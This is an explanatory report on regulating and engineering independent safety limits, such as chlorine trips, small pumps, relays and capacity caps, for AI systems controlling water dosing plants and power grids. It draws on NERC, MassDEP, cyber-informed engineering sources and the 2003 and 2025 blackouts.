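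The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified it to do so in 2006 under the Federal Power Act, according to NERC's comments to the US Department of Energy about AI. In the United States, the standards become binding once FERC approves them. They cover the transmission network and the power plants needed to keep it reliable, but not local distribution lines.

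Three groups of standards could affect an AI system in a grid control room:

- **Protection.** Owners must test and maintain their protection systems at set intervals. This includes the relays, the instruments and batteries that serve them, and the circuits that trip the breakers.
- **Data quality.** Grid operators need a procedure for judging the quality of their real-time data and dealing with problems.
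- **Security.** Operators must control access to critical computer systems and, for the more important ones, authorise and record changes. The test is whether the loss or misuse of a system could harm the grid within 15 minutes.

The protection standards require owners to keep independent devices working, which goes further than most of the water rules. But a relay mainly disconnects equipment that has a fault. An ordinary fault relay won't stop an AI system from wrongly opening the breaker on a healthy line, because an open breaker is normally the safe state for the equipment, even though customers might lose power.

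The data-quality rules address false readings more directly, although a procedure may not catch falsified readings that agree with each other.

AI that sends commands to breakers would very likely meet the 15-minute test for the security rules, while a long-term planning model would not. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, an article by a training company, notes that NERC's security standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. A utility that retrains a model every week would have to decide whether each version is a change that needs authorisation. Even perfect access control would not detect a voltage sensor that has drifted without any tampering.

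NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time control room operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes rapid growth in AI research and products as the grid becomes more complex. The paper may influence later standards, but it is not binding.

State regulators may act sooner on the parts of the grid that NERC doesn't cover. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of risks from "growing dependency". Chung and Zhang tested a voltage controller for a local network of the kind outside NERC's authority. Many small solar and battery sites also connect to such networks, and Lee expects some early AI control there.

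### One dosing plant under each set of rules

Suppose an AI system adjusts the dosing plant's chlorine feed in order to reduce chemical use. A wired interlock stops the feed when the water pump stops, but the plant has no second chlorine probe and no high-chlorine trip. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to the plant.

| Rule or advice | Status | Main effect on this plant | Requires a chlorine trip with its own probe? |
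|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin code | Binding | Pump interlock, flow pacing and a way back to manual control | No |
| New Jersey code | Binding | Pump interlock, and pacing by flow or residual | No |
| New Hampshire criteria | Condition of approval | Two safeguards against overfeeding | No, but a chlorine analyser with a cut-off can count as one |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably no high-risk duties, because the AI is there for efficiency | No |
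| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary | Human in the loop, fallback to ordinary control, updated safety procedures | No |
| NERC standards | Binding on the high-voltage grid | None, because they don't apply to waterworks | No |

The plant could therefore meet every requirement in the table that applies to it, except perhaps New Hampshire's, and still add too much chlorine to the water when its only probe freezes. A human in the loop would help only if that person checked the chlorine without relying on that probe.

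The EU result changes if the AI decides when to cut the pump's power. The AI then performs a protective function and could become high-risk, at least at a designated utility. In that case, the Act would require risk management, testing and protection against data poisoning. A plant that uses AI as a trip could face stricter legal duties than a plant with an AI controller and no trip, even though the second plant has less protection.

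A regulator could close much of this gap without a new law on AI. New Hampshire already accepts a continuous analyser with its own disconnect as a safeguard. If the state required this analyser and required it to be separate from the one that controls the dose, the rule would cover a frozen probe whether the system was run by AI or an ordinary PLC.

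## How is an independent limit built, and what does it cost?

A rule that requires a second chlorine analyser leaves several decisions to the utility, such as what the analyser switches off, at what chlorine level, and who can change the setting. Chlorine is also harder to limit than pressure or water level, because a chlorine trip needs an electronic sensor, while a spring can respond to pressure and a float to water level. A plant can rely less on that trip if its other equipment is too small to do much harm.

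### Pumps and tanks too small to do much harm

*’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)*, an article from WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information centre, suggests choosing a pump size that makes a dangerous overdose much less likely. The dosing plant's smaller pump does this because it can't raise the chlorine above 3.5 mg/L, even at full flow.

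Common sizing rules allow much larger pumps. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, MassDEP (2016), wants a pump's normal setting to be at least 10% of its range so that it doses accurately, which allows a pump that can deliver up to ten times the normal dose. For motor-driven pumps with several pulley sizes, the cap is 20 times the best dose. At the dosing plant, these rules would allow doses of up to 10 and 20 mg/L, respectively.

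A day tank, which is a small chemical tank that staff refill from bulk storage, can limit the total dose. Idaho's code, as published by Justia (2022), limits a day tank to 30 hours' supply, which is 12.5 kg of chlorine for the dosing plant. When the probe froze at 0.8 mg/L in the earlier example, the smaller pump took 12.5 hours to reach full speed. A full day tank would run dry after about 13 hours, so customers would get the strongest dose for only about half an hour. After that, the water would have no chlorine, so the plant also needs protection against underdosing.

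Automatic refilling would remove this limit. MassDEP requires manual control of refilling unless it approves something else.

### Springs, floats and wires

A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring. MassDEP requires one on the outlet of each liquid chemical pump, with a pipe back to the tank. It also requires the day tank to have a level switch that stops a motor-driven refill pump before the tank overflows.

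The American Public Works Association (APWA) gives a similar example for water mains, in which a pressure switch after each pump is wired to the pump's controller. The switch is fully independent only if it interrupts the pump's power or starter circuit, not if it just sends a signal to a program.

Pressure is a poor sign that water is moving, because a closed pipe can stay under pressure. This may be why MassDEP calls pressure switches unreliable and bans them as the main interlock for chemical feeds. It requires a link to the water pump's motor, plus either a flow meter or a thermal switch, which detects flow by how quickly the water carries away heat. The meter or thermal switch should detect when the motor is running but the pump is moving no water.

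### Safety controllers and protective relays

A separate safety controller is useful when a trip has to combine several measurements or shut equipment down in a particular order. The 61508 Association prefers that separate teams design the control and safety systems, but a utility with two technicians doesn't have enough people for that. Such a utility would find a few relays easier to understand and test than a safety controller.

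A trip with a wired output can still depend on software. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes a battery whose management system compares a temperature reading with a stored limit and disconnects the battery through a 12-volt relay signal. An intruder can't alter that signal over the network, but could prevent the disconnection by changing the temperature limit in software. A thermal switch in the relay circuit would not depend on the stored limit.

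On the grid, a protective relay doesn't depend on the control centre's data, but its settings have to suit the condition of the grid.

| Limit | False readings it survives | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Small pump or day tank | All | Staff fit a bigger pump or use a stronger chemical, or low flow raises the dose |
| Relief valve | All | It sticks, corrodes or is too small to release enough |
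| Float switch in the power supply | All readings from other sensors | It jams, sits at the wrong height or stays disabled after a test |
| Hardwired trip with its own analyser | All readings from the control probe | Its analyser drifts, or staff leave a bypass on |
| Separate safety controller with its own sensors | All readings from the control sensors | Its sensors fail, or someone alters its program |
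| Protective relay | False data in the control centre | Its instruments fail, or its settings disconnect healthy equipment |

### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering is an approach from the US Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers assume an attacker has already beaten the security controls, identify the worst possible result, and change the equipment to prevent it or make it less harmful.

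*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) applies cyber-informed engineering to a pumping station whose owner wants to control the pumps through a cloud service. The software supplier and cloud company pass a thorough security review. The engineers then ask what an attacker could still do, and find that rapidly switching the pumps on and off could damage them and cause an 18-month outage.

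Their solution is a timer relay, a small device that can enforce a pause between starts. With a ten-minute pause, for example, a pump could start at most six times an hour, whatever the cloud service commanded. The relay needs no sensor, so false readings can't affect it.

The station's designers also chose a simple on-off relay over a networked variable-speed drive, because the pump needed only one speed. This avoided a device that an attacker could have reconfigured, but a plant that needs several pump speeds could not use a simple relay.

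The supplier in the example also offers remote control of the chlorinator, which staff are used to operating by hand. Lampe and Wright ask whether the dose is fixed by wiring or adjustable, how staff would know the chlorine had gone in, and what they would do if the screen showed an empty tank as full. A utility should ask an AI supplier the same questions.

*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) sorts engineered controls into three types. A physical device can replace digital logic, work alongside it as a backup, or enforce an outer limit. A high-chlorine trip enforces an outer limit and leaves the AI system free to adjust the dose below that limit.

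The pumping station is a fictional teaching example, so it doesn't show how much the method reduces accidents. Lampe and Gold also acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for one situation.

### A chlorine safeguard for the dosing plant

Massachusetts comes closer to requiring a suitable trip than the states compared earlier. For chlorine and other chemicals that could endanger the public, MassDEP requires an analyser that stops both the water pump and the chemical pump when a reading is dangerously out of range. A utility can apply for a waiver, and a plant with staff on site at all hours doesn't need the automatic shutdown. MassDEP's *Guidelines for Public Water Systems* (2010) say the department has the legal authority to require compliance.

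The chapter on chemical feeds does not require this analyser to be separate from the one that controls the dose, but the design below separates them. The design's numbers are illustrative and based on a flow of 10,000 cubic metres a day and a chlorine target of 1.0 mg/L.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | A pump that can feed at most 35 kg of chlorine a day, and a 30-hour day tank that staff refill by hand |
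| Sensor | A second chlorine analyser that uses a different measuring method, with its own sample line and no network connection |
| High trip | 2.0 mg/L for 10 minutes |
| Low trip | 0.3 mg/L for 30 minutes, after an alarm at 0.5 mg/L |
| Shut-off | A relay that cuts power to the chemical pump, ahead of its speed drive, and to the water pump |
| Loss of power, signal or sample water | Both pumps stop |
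| Changes to settings | At a locked panel on site, by a certified operator with a second person's approval |
| Restart | On site, after a certified operator has found the cause |
| Proof test | Monthly, with a solution of known strength |
| Manual operation | A fixed pump speed set by hand, with the trip still active |

The high trip must be set below the highest concentration the pump can produce. At full flow, this pump can't raise the concentration above 3.5 mg/L, so a trip at 4.0 mg/L, the US limit for the annual average, would never act. A trip at 2.0 mg/L would act about five hours after the control probe froze at 0.8 mg/L.

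A sudden command for full speed would be harder to catch in time. If water takes 20 minutes to reach the analyser and the trip has a further 10-minute delay, about 210 cubic metres of water at 3.5 mg/L will leave the dosing point before the pumps stop. Mixing that water into a storage tank holding 1,000 cubic metres at 1.0 mg/L would raise the tank to about 1.4 mg/L. Without a storage tank, the first customers would get the full 3.5 mg/L.

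The trip responds to the chlorine left in the water, not the amount fed. On a day when the water consumes 2.5 mg/L, the controller can therefore feed 3.5 mg/L without causing a needless shutdown.

The PLC can receive a copy of the second analyser's reading for comparison, but neither the PLC nor the AI system should be able to change the trip's settings.

MassDEP accepts three ways to test the alarms, and one is to change their set points through the SCADA system. If a plant can do this, an intruder could also change the alarm limits. Using a chemical standard avoids this problem and also tests the probe. The test should continue until both pumps have stopped and the alarm has reached the operator on call.

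MassDEP requires these tests every quarter. The earlier calculation assumed that the trip fails 1 time in 100, which may be too optimistic for an analyser that gets dirty. If the analyser develops 0.2 hidden faults a year, quarterly testing gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.025. Monthly testing reduces it to about 0.008, which is below the assumed 0.01.

Technicians sometimes need to run the chemical pump with the trip bypassed. MassDEP allows this for at most an hour, after which a timer stops the pump. Manual operation during a cyberattack can last much longer, so the trip should stay in the circuit. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, kept supplying customers by running its system manually after an attack in November 2023. Lampe and Gold recommend regular practice and written procedures so that staff can still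 operate manually.

### Needless trips and neglected tests

There seems to be no reliable published price for adding a chlorine trip to an existing plant. MassDEP says only that utilities of any size can benefit from PLCs and shouldn't assume the cost is prohibitive. The labour and stored water that a trip requires are easier to estimate.

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a fictional small utility whose staff drive one to two hours to reach remote pumping stations, which add chemicals to the water. If the utility had 20 stations and each test took four hours including the drive, monthly testing would take 960 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. Quarterly testing would take 320 hours.

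If each trip also stopped its station needlessly twice a year, staff would have 40 extra call-outs a year and might start leaving the trips bypassed. An interlock that staff routinely bypass or nobody tests can be worse than none if the utility still relies on it.

Needless trips also use up stored water. If an operator takes three hours to arrive and restart the dosing plant, customers will draw 1,250 cubic metres in the meantime. A plant with less storage could lose pressure. Three analysers with a two-out-of-three vote would prevent most needless trips, but staff would have three instruments to clean and calibrate.

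A town with only one water source may not be able to stop pumping for long. MassDEP requires an immediate alarm where supply can't be interrupted, but doesn't say whether the alarm can replace the automatic shutdown.

These costs are a reason to fit trips only where a hazard study finds a serious danger, and to use physical limits wherever possible. A smaller pump, for example, costs nothing extra to test and never stops the supply by mistake. Procedures are cheap too, but Idaho National Laboratory ranks them as less effective than changing the equipment.

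MassDEP's exemption for plants staffed at all hours is reasonable if the staff check the water independently. A utility that uses AI to cut its night shift would remove the reason for the exemption, and should install the automatic shutdown first.

### When disconnection spreads a blackout

On a power grid, disconnecting equipment can make conditions worse for everything that stays connected.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. Several lines in Ohio had touched trees and disconnected, so the remaining lines carried more current. The local utility's alarm software had failed without its operators realising, and the regional coordinator's state estimation was not working properly for much of the afternoon. A relay then disconnected a major line that had no fault, because its high current and low voltage matched the relay's setting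 for a distant short circuit. Other lines and power plants disconnected over the next few minutes.

The joint US–Canadian task force concluded in 2004 that the utility had not understood its system's weaknesses, noticed that its condition was worsening, or kept trees away from its lines. It also found that the regional coordinator had given inadequate support, and that relays with this kind of setting had helped the blackout spread.

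On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people lost power when the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The main problem was high voltage. Many generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

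ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, gives the main steps:

- At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 MW disconnected across several provinces.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

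Power Magazine reports that some generators disconnected at voltages below the limits in the rules, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV temporarily, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when frequency falls, worked as designed but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them on by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automating the switching, so keeping a person in the loop is not always safer.

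The panel of 49 experts blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generator disconnections. It recommended that grid operators check generators' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections even on ordinary days. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had also called for a review of overvoltage settings, although it had an interest in how investigators divided the blame. Some details remain uncertain, and Modern Power Systems reported after the panel's interim findings that some data from Spanish companies were still missing.

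### Why a fixed limit suits a tank better than a grid

A high-level switch on a water tank only has to measure the level in that tank, and it has a clear safe response, which is to stop the pump. This lowers the risk of an overflow and doesn't raise the level in any other tank. Stored water usually gives staff some time to fix the problem.

A voltage limit on a generator works differently, because disconnecting the generator can raise the voltage further. Suppose four solar plants each hold the local voltage down by 2 kV, and their relays disconnect them at 434, 436, 438 and 440 kV. If the voltage reaches 434 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 436 kV. That disconnects the second plant, and so on until all four are off and the voltage is 442 kV. Each relay works correctly on a true reading, but together they turn a small disturbance into a large one. If all four relays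 had been set at 440 kV, none would have acted.

Grid equipment still needs fixed limits, because a short circuit or extreme voltage can destroy it. But engineers have to coordinate those limits and their time delays across the system, and recheck them when the mix of generators changes. No single threshold can keep supply and demand in balance across a whole grid.

A grid operator can instead limit how much equipment one AI system controls, which is the same idea as the small chlorine pump. If a single system ran 100 battery sites of 25 MW each, one false signal could make it disconnect 2,500 MW, about as much generation as Spain lost in the 78 seconds before its grid began to collapse. The operator could cap the capacity each system controls at an amount the grid can lose safely. Dividing the sites among several systems would help only if those systems didn't all rely on the same data.
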